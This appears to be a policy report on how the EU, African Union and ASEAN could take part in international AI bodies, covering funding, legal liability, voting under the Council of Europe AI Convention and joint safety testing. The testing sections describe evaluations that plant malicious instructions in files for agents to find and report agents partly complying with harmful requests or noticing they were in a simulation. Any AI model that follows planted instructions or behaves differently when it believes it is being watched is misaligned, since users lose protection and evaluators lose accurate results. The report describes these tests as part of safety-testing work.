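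Governments that pay through such an agency usually want a say in how it is run. Under Fusion for Energy's *Rules of Procedure* (2015), Euratom, France and Germany each had five votes on its governing board, while Austria and Belgium had two each and Estonia had one. Estonia had no vote of its own in ITER.

Members can also contribute in kind. ITER's members supply the parts for about 90 percent of the machine, according to a presentation at the ICTP-IAEA Fusion Energy School (2026). The ITER Organization's *2024 Financial Report* (2025) recorded €386 million in cash contributions and €216 million in kind for 2024. For an AI testing agency, the equivalent would be evaluators and computing time.

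The EU could easily afford €50 million a year. Its revenue comes from customs duties, a small part of value-added tax, a charge on unrecycled plastic packaging and, above all, payments from member states in proportion to their national income. The annual budget is around €190 billion, so the contribution would take less than 0.03 percent of it. The EU already pays much more to ITER. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Fusion energy* reports that the governments agreed on a Euratom contribution of €5.61 billion for 2021 to 2027, or about €800 million a year. The ITER agreement lasts for an initial 35 years, but each EU spending plan covers only seven, so the EU funds its commitment through successive plans.

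Agreeing to pay a fixed share of a project's costs is riskier than agreeing to pay a fixed sum when the total is unknown. In 2001 Europe expected to pay €2.7 billion towards building ITER, but by 2010 the cap on its contribution had risen to €6.6 billion, according to Research Professional News (2017). As the host, Euratom cannot withdraw from the ITER agreement. Other members can withdraw after ten years, but they still owe their contributions to construction. An AI agency's computing costs could be just as hard to predict, so a regional body would be wise to ask for a ceiling in euros as well as a percentage.

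The AU would find a standing contribution harder to pay. It depends on assessed payments from its members, which often arrive late, and on outside donors, who pay for most of its programmes. In 2016 its leaders agreed to fund it through a 0.2 percent levy on eligible imports, but fewer than half of the members have introduced it. Recent AU budgets have been about $600 million a year. A €10 million share in the testing agency would take roughly 2 percent of that, or about €180,000 per member state. This is affordable in principle, but the agency would be relying on 55 governments to pay on time. If donors paid instead, other members might reasonably ask whether the seat belonged to the AU or to its donors.

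ASEAN's central budget is smaller still, at roughly $20 million a year, and its charter requires member states to fund the secretariat equally, so Laos pays as much as Singapore. Taking a €10 million share out of that budget would cripple the secretariat, but if eleven states split the share equally, each would pay only about €900,000. ASEAN could also raise the money through a separate fund in which richer members paid more. The FAO's arrangement would be simpler for both ASEAN and the AU, because the regional body would pay only for its own membership and the states would pay for the work.

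### Who answers for a breach

Suppose the members of the testing agency promise to keep the models they test secure, and a model leaks in Europe. The country whose company built it wants compensation. Whether it should claim from the EU or from a member state depends on who caused the leak and who made the promise.

In 2011 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted general rules on the responsibility of international organisations, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *2011 Draft Articles on the Responsibility of International Organizations* (2011). The rules are not a treaty, and *The Articles on the Responsibility of International Organisations* records that the UN General Assembly only took note of them. They therefore carry weight mainly as the experts' view of what the law is or should be.

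Under these articles, an organisation is responsible when an act counts as its own and breaches one of its obligations. Its staff's official acts count as its own even if the staff exceed their authority. If the AI Office leaked the model, the EU would be responsible. If a French testing team on loan to the office leaked it, the EU would be responsible as long as it had effective control over the team's work. If a national institute working for its own government leaked it, a claim would naturally be against that government, provided it had joined the agreement.

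The EU is an awkward case because national authorities carry out most EU law. In WTO disputes, the EU has generally accepted responsibility for what national customs offices do under its rules. Article 64 of the International Law Commission's articles on the responsibility of international organisations allows special rules like this to override the general ones. The AI Act similarly divides supervision between the AI Office, which covers general-purpose models, and national authorities, which cover most other systems. An AI agreement would need to settle whether the EU is also responsible for what those national authorities do.

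The articles also try to stop a regional body and its members from avoiding their obligations by acting through each other. If the EU had promised to share test results and then ordered its states to withhold them, Article 17 would make the EU responsible, even if the states had promised nothing. Under Article 61, a state that had promised to share results would be responsible if it took advantage of the EU's competence over the subject and caused the EU to withhold them.

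Membership alone doesn't make a state liable for what its organisation does. Under Article 62, a state is liable only if it has accepted responsibility towards the injured party or has led that party to rely on it. Even then, its responsibility is presumed to be subsidiary, so it pays only if the organisation fails to. This matters most for the AU and ASEAN, because a country could win a case against either and find little money to collect. Under Article 40, members must help their organisation pay, but only as far as its rules require.

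According to the commission's commentary, published by the United Nations, one delegation suggested during the drafting that members should bear subsidiary liability where an organisation's work involved dangerous resources. The commission kept the narrower rule. The suggestion seems sensible for an agency that handles dangerous AI models, and a country dealing with a poorly funded regional body would have good reason to insist on it.

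Mixed agreements give outsiders a stronger claim. If the EU and its member states both sign and the text doesn't divide responsibility between them, the commentary treats them as jointly responsible. It cites a 1994 judgment in which the Court of Justice held the Community and its states jointly liable to a group of African, Caribbean and Pacific countries for every obligation under a cooperation agreement, including financial aid. The injured country can claim against either, but it cannot recover more than it lost. Whoever pays may try to recover the money from the others.

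A clear division of responsibility leaves outsiders with fewer parties to pursue, but they still ask for declarations of competence because they usually want the promise kept more than they want damages. If only the EU can change a rule on AI testing, there is no point in complaining to Germany. Outsiders also need to know who is entitled to vote and whose signature counts.

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea of 1982 has an especially thorough procedure for regional bodies that want to join. Its terms took weeks of article-by-article consultation, as the United Nations' *Report of the President on the question of participation in the convention* describes. Under the United Nations' *Annex IX. Participation by International Organizations*, a regional body may sign once a majority of its member states have signed. When it signs, and again when it formally joins, it must declare which of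 the convention's subjects its states have transferred to it. Member states that are parties to the convention make matching declarations. As in the FAO, the states are presumed to keep competence over any subject not declared as transferred. The body and its states must promptly report any later change in competence.

Any other party may also ask who has competence over a particular question or who is responsible for a particular matter. Only the body and its member states can clarify this, so they become jointly and severally liable if they fail to say who is responsible within a reasonable time or if they contradict each other. The injured party can then claim the full amount from any one of them.

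The right to ask would be especially useful for AI, because a declaration written before the AI Act would already be out of date. The EU has often been slow to update its declarations under other treaties, so an AI agreement that relied on the declaration alone would soon be misleading.

### The complaint of double representation

Other governments object that if the EU sits beside its 27 member states, the same people are represented twice. They acted on this objection in 2010, when the UN General Assembly put off the EU's request for wider speaking rights after African and Caribbean states, among others, raised concerns. The Assembly approved the request in 2011, once the resolution let other regional bodies seek similar rights.

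The EU's presence is usually said to add no votes. Annex IX of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea provides that a regional body's participation shall "in no case entail an increase of the representation" its states would otherwise have. A state that stays out of the convention also cannot gain rights through the body. The FAO goes further and bars regional bodies from election to its 49-member Council, so the EU cannot add a seat to those its states hold.

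Annex IX also excludes the body's own ratification from the number needed to bring the convention into force. This matters little for a large treaty, but some AI agreements need very few ratifications, and WAICO's needs only three. If a similar agreement admitted the EU and counted its ratification, the EU and two of its member states could bring it into force by themselves.

These rules govern the number of votes, but they don't remove the advantage of acting as a bloc. Twenty-seven governments voting separately may disagree or fail to turn up, whereas a bloc vote under the FAO's rules always counts as 27. Where competence is shared, the EU can also make a point and then have its states repeat it. Governments in other regions coordinate their votes too, as defenders of the EU can point out, but they remain free to vote differently.

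The objection is therefore strongest in small AI initiatives, where the fairest answer is probably a fixed weight, as in ITER, or a single vote for the EU in place of its members. The EU sometimes asks for more, as when it sought 27 votes under the Council of Europe's AI treaty.

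## What happened when the EU joined the first AI treaty?

On 15 May 2026 the EU ratified the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (the Convention), the first legally binding international treaty on AI. It joined in place of its 27 member states, none of which has signed. The Convention has not yet taken effect, and nobody knows how many votes the EU will have when it does.

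### What the Convention requires

A Council of Europe committee drafted the Convention between June 2022 and March 2024, and the Council of Europe (2024) opened it for signature that September. Each party must take measures to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For example, people whose rights an AI system may significantly affect must be able to complain to an authority and to get enough information to contest the system's decisions. Each party must have a way to assess and limit the risks of AI, including by requiring tests before a system's first use "where appropriate". It must also consider whether to ban some uses, have an independent body to oversee compliance, and report on its progress within two years of joining.

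These duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies working for them. For other companies, each party must declare whether it will apply the same duties or take "other appropriate measures". Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)* reports that the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly criticised this unequal treatment and urged governments to apply the full duties to companies when they ratified. The EU and Norway declared that they would do this, while Ukraine chose other measures.

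For AI safety, the exclusions are more important. The Convention does not cover national defence, and a party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company that trains a dangerous model and keeps it in the laboratory would mostly fall outside the treaty. The Convention is therefore good evidence of how the EU joins an AI treaty, but weaker evidence of how it would join one about the most advanced models.

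### Twenty months from signature to ratification

The Council of the EU, where ministers from the member states meet, authorised the EU's signature on 28 August 2024. (This council is separate from the Council of Europe.) Twenty-four governments voted in favour and three abstained, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2024). The EU signed on 5 September, the first day it could, but the European Commission did not propose ratification until nine months later, on 3 June 2025.

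The European Parliament had to consent, and did so on 11 March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Parliament, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*). EU foreign ministers gave final approval on 21 April. The decision was item 32 on the *List of 'A' Items* (Council of the European Union, 2026), which covers business that ministers normally approve without debate. The EU completed its ratification on 15 May at a meeting in Chișinău, Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026).

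The EU took twenty months to ratify, which is a long time for a treaty that required no new EU law. The other signatories have been slower, though all are single states with no bloc to consult. A Dutch government register, Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, listed 21 signatories on 23 October 2026, including the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Japan, but only the EU had ratified.

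The Convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. It then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. Four ratifications were still missing in late October, so the earliest possible date is 1 February 2027.

The EU's decision to join without its member states makes this threshold harder to reach. Its ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe. Its 27 member states are, but they are not joining the Convention. The three must therefore come from the other 19 members, of which 15 have signed and Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Turkey have not. If EU states had been free to join, the EU and four of them could have brought the Convention into force by themselves.

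Other countries might have resented that. The law of the sea convention avoids the problem by not counting a regional body's own ratification. The AI negotiators knew they faced a similar question, since a footnote in the draft published by the Council of Europe (2023) said that they would examine how to count the EU. The final text has no special rule for this.

### Why only the EU joined

The legal argument rests on the EU's exclusive competence over any agreement that may affect its common rules. By the European Commission's reading of the case law, it is enough if EU law already covers the treaty's subject to a large extent, even if the treaty and the EU's rules do not match exactly.

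The Commission therefore compared the Convention with the AI Act. Both base their definition of an AI system on the OECD's, cover public bodies and companies, and leave out national security, military activities and research. Much of their content also overlaps, including risk assessment, record-keeping, the labelling of AI-generated material and notice to people that they are dealing with a machine. The Commission concluded that the Convention may affect the AI Act's rules and that the EU alone should join. A member state with its own commitments under the treaty might interpret them differently from the AI Act, or support an amendment that conflicts with the Act.

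The ministers had accepted this reasoning when they authorised signature, and repeated it in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), which approved ratification. They also relied on EU laws about discrimination, personal data, online platforms, political advertising and defective products. These laws strengthen the case because the AI Act only partly covers the Convention's general duties to protect democratic debate and equality.

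Portugal disagreed in a statement attached to the 2024 vote, arguing that the Convention covers matters of shared competence because it does not completely exempt national security. A party that excludes its security services must still ensure that they respect international law, including human rights law, and the party's own democratic institutions. Portugal pointed out that the member states had never transferred competence over national security to the EU.

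The Commission has the better argument, although Portugal is right about the wording. The Convention places defence outside its scope but says only that a party "shall not be required" to apply it to national security. Still, the rest of the national security clause mostly reminds states of obligations they already have, and it would be strange for half a sentence to require 27 more ratifications. The Court of Justice would decide the question if anyone brought a case.

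The member states will have to follow the Convention even though they are not joining it themselves, because under EU law an agreement that the EU concludes also binds them. A French ministry that uses AI, for example, will have to comply. But if it breaks the rules, other parties will have to raise the matter with the EU, because France is not itself a party to the Convention.

Ratification also changes little inside the EU for now, because the decision allows the EU to carry out the Convention only through the AI Act and other EU law. Its main effect may come once the treaty is in force, when the EU could not weaken the AI Act below the Convention's minimum without breaking an international commitment. That minimum is fairly low, since many duties apply only "as appropriate".

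The treaty's negotiators seem to have expected EU member states to become parties themselves. Article 27 allows "Parties which are members of the European Union" to apply EU rules among themselves, but there are currently none. The clause still has some use because it also covers other parties bound by EU rules, such as Norway through its place in the EU's internal market.

### The national security limit

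Under Decision 2026/1080, the Commission should not discuss or take any position on AI activities related to national security when it speaks for the EU at the Conference of the Parties, the meeting where the parties will review how the Convention is working. The ministers' reason is that national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state.

This restriction is wider than the exemption in the AI Act, which covers only systems used *exclusively* for national security. If hospitals and an intelligence agency used the same general-purpose model, the Commission would supervise the model under the AI Act but could not discuss the agency's use of it at the conference.

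Nobody else could easily speak for Europe on the subject either. Each of the 27 member states may send one representative, but the representatives attend as part of the EU delegation, and their governments are not parties. If the United Kingdom wanted to discuss how intelligence services use AI, it would have to approach European governments outside the conference.

The gap does little harm here because the Convention hardly touches national security. It would do much more harm in an agreement on advanced AI. A model that can find weaknesses in software or help to design weapons is a commercial product under EU law and also a security concern for every government. The EU could not negotiate properly about such a model if the Commission had to stay silent on security, so the member states would need seats of their own.

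### One vote or twenty-seven?

The Convention has no voting formula. The Council of Europe's secretariat proposed one, which appeared in square brackets in the 2023 draft. It would have given the EU one vote for each member state that was a party to the Convention, provided those states did not also vote. This resembles the FAO's rule and has the same flaw as the Marrakesh Treaty's. With no member states as parties, the EU would have had no votes, so it is better off without the clause.

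The parties must adopt rules of procedure by consensus within twelve months of the Convention taking effect. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) defines consensus as nobody maintaining an objection. Any party can therefore stop the EU from getting 27 votes, and the EU can reject rules that give it only one. The treaty provides no default if the parties cannot agree. By ratifying first, the EU has at least ensured it will take part in this negotiation.

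Suppose that the Convention eventually covers all 46 members of the Council of Europe, with 19 of them as parties and the other 27 represented by the EU. There would then be 20 parties, and the EU's share of the votes would be either

1 ÷ 20 = 5%

or

27 ÷ (27 + 19) = 27 ÷ 46 = 58.7%

With one vote, the EU would have the same voting weight as San Marino. With 27, it could pass any decision that needed a simple majority of 24 votes. A two-thirds majority would take 31 votes, so the EU would need four more votes to pass such a decision but could block it alone.

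Countries outside the Council of Europe would reduce the EU's share if they joined. Eleven of them took part in the negotiations and can sign the treaty. Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay have signed, while Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru have not.

| Parties beside the EU | EU share with 1 vote | EU share with 27 votes | What the EU could pass alone with 27 votes |
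|---|---|---|---|
| Four, the minimum for the treaty to take effect | 20% | 87.1% | Everything except decisions by consensus or unanimity |
| The 20 states that have signed | 4.8% | 57.4% | Simple-majority decisions |
| All 19 other Council of Europe members | 5% | 58.7% | Simple-majority decisions |
| Those 19 and the five outside signatories | 4% | 52.9% | Simple-majority decisions |
| Those 19 and all eleven outside negotiators | 3.2% | 47.4% | Nothing |

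If all 19 other Council of Europe members joined, the EU would lose its automatic majority when the eighth outside country became a party.

The first row is the most awkward for the EU. There may be only a handful of parties when they write the rules, and the EU will be asking the others to accept a system in which it outvotes them 27 to 4. It would hold a two-thirds majority by itself until the fourteenth other party joined. One solution would be to give the EU its 27 votes but also require a minimum number of parties to support each decision, as ITER does.

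Both sides have a reasonable argument. Opponents can cite the *Explanatory Report*, which describes the conference as ensuring "equal participation of all Parties". The EU can reply that its member states already have 27 of the 46 votes in the Committee of Ministers, the Council of Europe's main decision-making body, and that sharing a single vote would penalise them for having a common AI law.

The EU can also point out that it will pay for the conference in addition to its 27 member states. Members of the Council of Europe pay through the organisation's ordinary budget, whether or not they are parties, so the 27 states will pay that way. Parties that are not members, such as the EU, pay a separate contribution, and the EU has to agree the amount with the Committee of Ministers.

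The number of votes matters less than this dispute might suggest. The conference's recommendations on how to interpret the Convention are not binding, although parties should take them into account in good faith. The conference can also propose amendments, but the Committee of Ministers has to approve them and every party then has to accept them, so the EU could veto any new obligation with a single vote. With only one vote, however, the EU risks a series of recommendations that interpret the Convention differently from the AI Act, which would be embarrassing and might encourage legal challenges.

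### What happens if the EU fails to get 27 votes

Under Decision 2026/1080, the Commission should then propose allowing the member states to join alongside the EU. They would be using an EU power with the EU's permission, so they would have to follow a common position.

The Commission accepted this plan reluctantly. In a statement on the 2024 vote, it promised only to "consider other appropriate courses of action" and insisted on its right to decide what to propose. France replied, in effect, that it would hold the Commission to the plan, and that it would examine "all appropriate steps" if neither the votes nor the extra seats came about. By June 2025 the Commission had written the plan into its own proposal, but the plan appears in the decision's introductory recitals rather than in its binding articles.

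The plan gives the EU some leverage. The Convention is open to every member of the Council of Europe, so the other parties could not keep the EU states out. If a country blocked the EU's 27 votes, the 27 states might each join separately. If the rules then let the EU vote as well, the EU and its states would have 28 of 47 votes, or 59.6%.

But the threat would take years to carry out, because each state would have to ratify the treaty itself and would add only one vote. If 15 of them joined and the EU did not vote separately, they would have 15 of 34 votes (44.1%) in a conference with the 19 other Council of Europe members. Other parties may reasonably doubt that the EU would follow through, and refuse to give in.

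Having 27 votes would also oblige the Commission to consult more. The decision requires the ministers to be involved in forming any EU position, "whatever its nature", including informal views. In 2024, France asked for enough time to negotiate each position and for the Commission to report back fully. In practice, the Commission will speak for the EU, but the governments will have a large part in deciding what it says.

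### Later AI agreements

The member states took care not to make the Convention a precedent. According to the decision, the EU and its members should reassess the division of competence for each new agreement, including those on AI, and both should keep a "direct and active role".

The reasoning still suggests how the EU would join later AI treaties. A treaty on testing general-purpose models before companies sell them in Europe would overlap heavily with the AI Act, so the EU would have a strong case for joining alone. The Act excludes military AI, and perhaps also research inside laboratories before a model's release, so treaties on those subjects would overlap with it much less. A serious agreement on advanced AI would probably cover all of these subjects, so it would likely be a mixed agreement.

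Negotiators of a future treaty would do well to settle the EU's votes in the treaty itself. Until a treaty is finished, other countries can make the EU's admission depend on an acceptable voting formula. They gave up that leverage under the Convention, because the EU has already joined and can veto the rules.

The case offers much less guidance for the AU and ASEAN. The Convention names the EU and otherwise admits only states, so neither organisation could join. None of the eleven countries outside the Council of Europe that negotiated it is African or Southeast Asian. Any other state can join only after the treaty takes effect, and only if it is invited with the consent of every existing party.

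The EU could join for its members because it had a common AI law that binds them and that it could use to carry out the treaty. The AU and ASEAN have no such law, so even with a more generous entry clause, other parties would still want a signature from each of their member governments.

The EU's demand for 27 votes could nevertheless set an example. If the AU ever had a common AI law and joined such a treaty on the same terms, it could ask for 55 votes, more than the combined total of the EU and the 19 Council of Europe members outside it.

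## Does regional membership make shared safety testing better and members safer?

The Network has published three joint tests of AI models since 2024. The EU's AI Office is the only regional body documented as taking part, and it made a useful technical contribution to the most recent test. Nobody has measured whether the EU or any other member became safer as a result. The EU also waited months in 2026 to test Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities from the American developer Anthropic, so membership in the Network does not guarantee access to the most dangerous systems.

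In principle, a regional body could spare each state the cost of its own evaluators for joint testing. Its office could also commission tests in the region's languages, give AI companies one contact instead of 27 or 55, and pass findings to states that have no safety institute. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from a Washington think tank, argued that institutes can save money by dividing up research instead of repeating it, but warned that cooperation takes up staff time.

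### The pilot and the multilingual exercise

In the November 2024 pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested one model, Llama 3.1 405B, on three sets of questions. The model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), which coded each member's documented role in all three joint testing exercises. The pilot's report names only the three institutes that led it, so the AI Office's part is unknown.

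Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the next exercise, in February 2025, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025). One strand covered cybersecurity. The other tested whether two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, followed safety rules in ten languages, using more than 6,000 translated prompts. Another AI model scored the answers, and people checked the scores.

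The automated scorer disagreed with the human reviewers more than 5% of the time in six of the ten languages, most often in Japanese (18.9%) and Telugu (15.0%). In Kiswahili, results for the two tested models differed by up to 31 percentage points. Models sometimes answered a harmful request with a disclaimer followed by part of the instructions. The AI Office contributed to the discussions and the cybersecurity analysis, but Adan and colleagues found no record of it running a model.

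### The July 2025 exercise on AI agents

The July 2025 exercise tested agents, which are AI models that plan and act through software tools instead of only answering questions. Nine of the ten members took part, all except the United States. It was the largest exercise the Network had run, according to *International joint testing exercise*, a summary by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), testers gave two agents the same 156 tasks in English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Some tasks were plainly criminal, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless, but the agent would find a malicious instruction hidden in a file or need to ask for more information to avoid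 a mistake. The tools only simulated their effects, so no money or private data moved.

An agent passed if it refused a criminal task, or if it handled a harmless one without doing damage. Two other AI models judged each run, but the pass rate came from human annotators:

pass rate = tasks that people marked as passes ÷ all tasks

The larger agent, a closed model, passed 46% of tasks on average, ranging from 33% to 57% across languages. The smaller one, whose weights are public, averaged 23%, ranging from 14% to 35%. In the earlier multilingual exercise, the best results for ordinary conversation were about 99%. The two exercises used different models and tasks, but the gap is large enough to suggest that agents are harder to make safe than chatbots.

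The AI judges were unreliable. One disagreed with the human annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. They were usually too lenient, and their error rates were generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. A government that relied on these judges in such languages could easily mistake an unsafe agent for a safe one.

Small differences between languages mean little here. For a pass rate of 46% on 156 tasks, the usual 95% margin of error is about eight percentage points either way:

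1.96 × √(0.46 × 0.54 ÷ 156) ≈ 0.08

Each result also came from a single run. Translation errors broke some of the tools, and a few agents detected they were in a simulation, which may have made them more likely to do harm.

UK AISI led the cybersecurity strand. The AI Office, UK AISI and Australia ran its tests (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). Two open-source models made ten attempts at each of 40 professional-level hacking puzzles from the Cybench collection and 79 easier ones from Intercode. The three teams first ran the same baseline. Each then changed different settings, such as the prompt, the available tools, the randomness of the model's output and the limit on tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes).

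Most of these changes made little difference. One model hit the limit of 2.5 million tokens on about 81% of the Cybench attempts it failed, yet doubling the limit produced almost no extra successes. The models ran into faults in the test environment on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, so their scores may understate what they could do.

These are lessons about how to test, which was the purpose of the exercise. Some may not apply to newer systems, and UK AISI warns that a more capable model might make good use of a larger token budget.

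Adan and colleagues found no further joint exercise published by October 2026. The Network has moved towards written guidance instead. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the Network presented its first best-practice document for outside evaluators at a meeting in Seoul in 2026, and that the document covers choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and drawing out a model's full abilities.

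### What the AI Office added

The table shows the work Adan and colleagues documented for the AI Office and the three Network members that belong to the EU, the AU or ASEAN.

| Member | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Commented on discussions and cybersecurity analysis | Ran cybersecurity tests and analysed the records |
| France | Supplied a cybersecurity benchmark; annotated French answers | Supplied fraud tasks; ran its own variations; annotated French answers |
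| Singapore | Led the multilingual strand and ran its main tests | Led the fraud and leakage strand and ran its main tests |
| Kenya | Annotated Kiswahili answers | Wrote ten fraud tasks; annotated Kiswahili answers; analysed cybersecurity records |

The AI Office went from commenting to running models in five months. The British and Australian teams could have managed without it, but a third team let them divide up the settings and try more of them. This is a modest improvement, and a national institute with the same skills could have provided it.

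The AI Office has not yet used its main regional advantage, which is language. France did the French annotation, and the July exercise covered only two of the EU's 24 official languages, English and French. Adding the other 22 on the same design would give human annotators this many runs to check:

22 languages × 156 tasks × 2 agents = 6,864 runs

That is too much for most national institutes, but a regional office could spread it across its member states. ASEAN has a similar opportunity. Singapore led the strand, yet the July exercise included no Malay, Indonesian, Thai or Vietnamese.

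Supplying languages does not make a region able to test models on its own. Kenya, for example, wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran them on its own platform with its own scoring rules. Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya ran a model in any exercise or had a right to repeat the tests later. They recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work.

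Canada has no recorded model runs either, so lack of money is not the whole explanation. Both countries may have preferred to specialise, and the published reports may leave out some of their work. But a regional body that wants to check other people's results should ask for computing time and model access before it offers translators.

### A research partner that can also impose fines

*Looking Ahead*, an Oxford policy brief by Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues (2025), compared the AI Office with UK AISI. Both develop evaluations, watch for new risks and take part in the Network, but only the AI Office helps apply rules and investigates breaches. When the brief came out in March 2025, UK AISI had evaluated 16 models, while the AI Office did not evaluate any until the July exercise.

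The brief describes four levels at which the two offices could engage with each other.

| Level | What the offices do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Collaboration | Solve a problem together | Jointly test a model after its release |
| Coordination | Adapt their separate work so that it fits together | Agree on who evaluates which models |
| Communication | Share information without expecting the other to change course | Tell each other about incidents |
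| Separation | Work alone | Test an unreleased model for national security threats |

Thurnherr and colleagues recommend working together more closely where information is not sensitive and working separately where it is. This is sensible, but members may then share least about the models that worry them most. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) also lets members withhold test results, because they plan to share them only "as appropriate".

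The AI Office's role as a regulator makes sharing harder still. A company may hesitate to let the Office's evaluators test its model if their colleagues can fine the company for what the tests find. Another institute that has promised to protect a company's secrets may worry about passing them to the Office, which could use them in an investigation.

These concerns became more pressing in August 2026, when the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that a Commission official promised a "constructive dialogue" with companies, while civil society groups wanted penalties used early. By late August the office had sent its first formal requests for information, some about safety and independent evaluations, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory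 Powers*.

Legal powers can also help secure access to models, and the dispute over Mythos is the best available test of which effect is stronger. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026. UK AISI had tested it by then, while Germany's cybersecurity agency had held talks with the company but could not test it, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*.

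In May the Commission had been asking for access to Anthropic's most advanced cyber AI model for weeks without success, although OpenAI was sharing its own cybersecurity model with the AI Office (The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*). A Commission spokesperson said the EU would make sure it got access, if needed, once its powers began in August (IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*).

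At the start of June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that Anthropic would give ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos. A month later, following a US export ban, ENISA still had no working access, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). ENISA was testing Mythos 5 in September, five months after the first announcement. It got access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of that model's release, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

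OpenAI's cooperation shows that a company will sometimes share a model with a regulator before it has to. It is less clear what changed for Anthropic. The new powers may have helped, but Anthropic had agreed in principle two months before they began, and the European Parliament was also pressing the company. Network membership was evidently not enough, since the EU and the United Kingdom were both members throughout but had very different access.

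The idea of a single European contact is also weak, because Anthropic dealt with the Commission, ENISA and at least one national agency. A regional body could be easier to work with if it separated its evaluators from its investigators and published rules on what they may share. Enforcement would then be slower when the evaluators find something serious.

### Safety networks in Southeast Asia and Africa

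ASEAN's leaders created their own AI safety network, ASEAN AI SAFE, in a declaration on 26 October 2025 (ASEAN (2025)). In August 2025, ASEAN's Secretary-General had called it the world's first AI safety network with regional endorsement and expected it to be in place by early 2026 (Kao (2025), in *SG Dr Kao Remarks for Opening Ceremony of ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit*).

The network is meant to support ASEAN's existing committees by pooling expertise, guiding policy and working with outside partners, according to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*. That sounds more like an advisory office than a testing laboratory. The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026) reported in January that Malaysia will host the secretariat in Kuala Lumpur. It is unclear what staff and budget the secretariat has, or whether it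 had started work by late 2026.

Under the simplest plan, Singapore would run tests while the other ten states supplied languages, local fraud cases and annotators. Singapore could then bring the results to the Network and share the Network's methods with its neighbours.

ASEAN states are also seeking other partners. In September 2026 Vietnam proposed that China and ASEAN cooperate on AI testing that accounts for local languages and cultures, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam seeks to build safe AI future with China, ASEAN* (2026). Singapore belongs to the Network and Vietnam has signed the WAICO agreement, so a shared ASEAN office could receive information from rival groups, and each group might then share less with it.

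Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but Adan and colleagues found no public record of dedicated computing power. African researchers already pool language work through Masakhane, a research community rather than an AU body. Its AfroBench test covers 64 African languages, and its IrokoBench test covers 17. Both relied on temporary credits from technology companies, so neither team has secured the means to keep testing new models.

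Adan and colleagues studied twelve African projects, only two of which controlled both the design of their tests and the resources to run them. One of these, a speech-recognition study by Sunbird AI in Uganda, needed only about 20 hours on a high-end graphics processor. Testing the most advanced models needs far more computing, but the AU could help without its own laboratory by negotiating long-term access to computing and models for teams like these.

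### Are the members safer?

The evidence so far covers how models scored, how often AI judges made mistakes and which member did which job. The claim that membership makes a state safer has been argued but not tested. Testing it would mean recording, for example, whether a shared finding led a government or company to fix a problem, and how quickly the same fix reached states outside the Network. Even good records would leave some doubt, because the Network has only ten members and they differ in almost every way.

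Access to findings is the weakest part of the argument, because the Network publishes its reports. Germany can read about the July 2025 exercise as easily as France can. Members do gain practical experience and hear the discussions behind the reports. A government cannot use the published scores to decide whether a particular product is safe, because Seah and colleagues withheld the names of the models.

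Membership could matter more for findings that institutes do not publish. According to UK AISI's summary of a paper for the Seoul meeting, Canada's institute argued for as much openness as possible but would withhold dangerous test data and ways around a model's safeguards. A regional office could hold such material for its member states. But Thurnherr and colleagues point out that every extra recipient makes a leak more likely, and a developer might reasonably refuse to let the AI Office share results with 27 governments. The office could still send those governments a general warning, which would help a power company prepare but would not let a national agency check the finding.

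The EU is better able than the AU or ASEAN to act on what it learns. If the AI Office discovers a weakness in a general-purpose model, it can seek a correction that protects people in all 27 member states, including those with no evaluators. This is the most convincing way a regional seat could make members safer. The AU and ASEAN cannot require a correction, so their members would have to act on a finding through national law.

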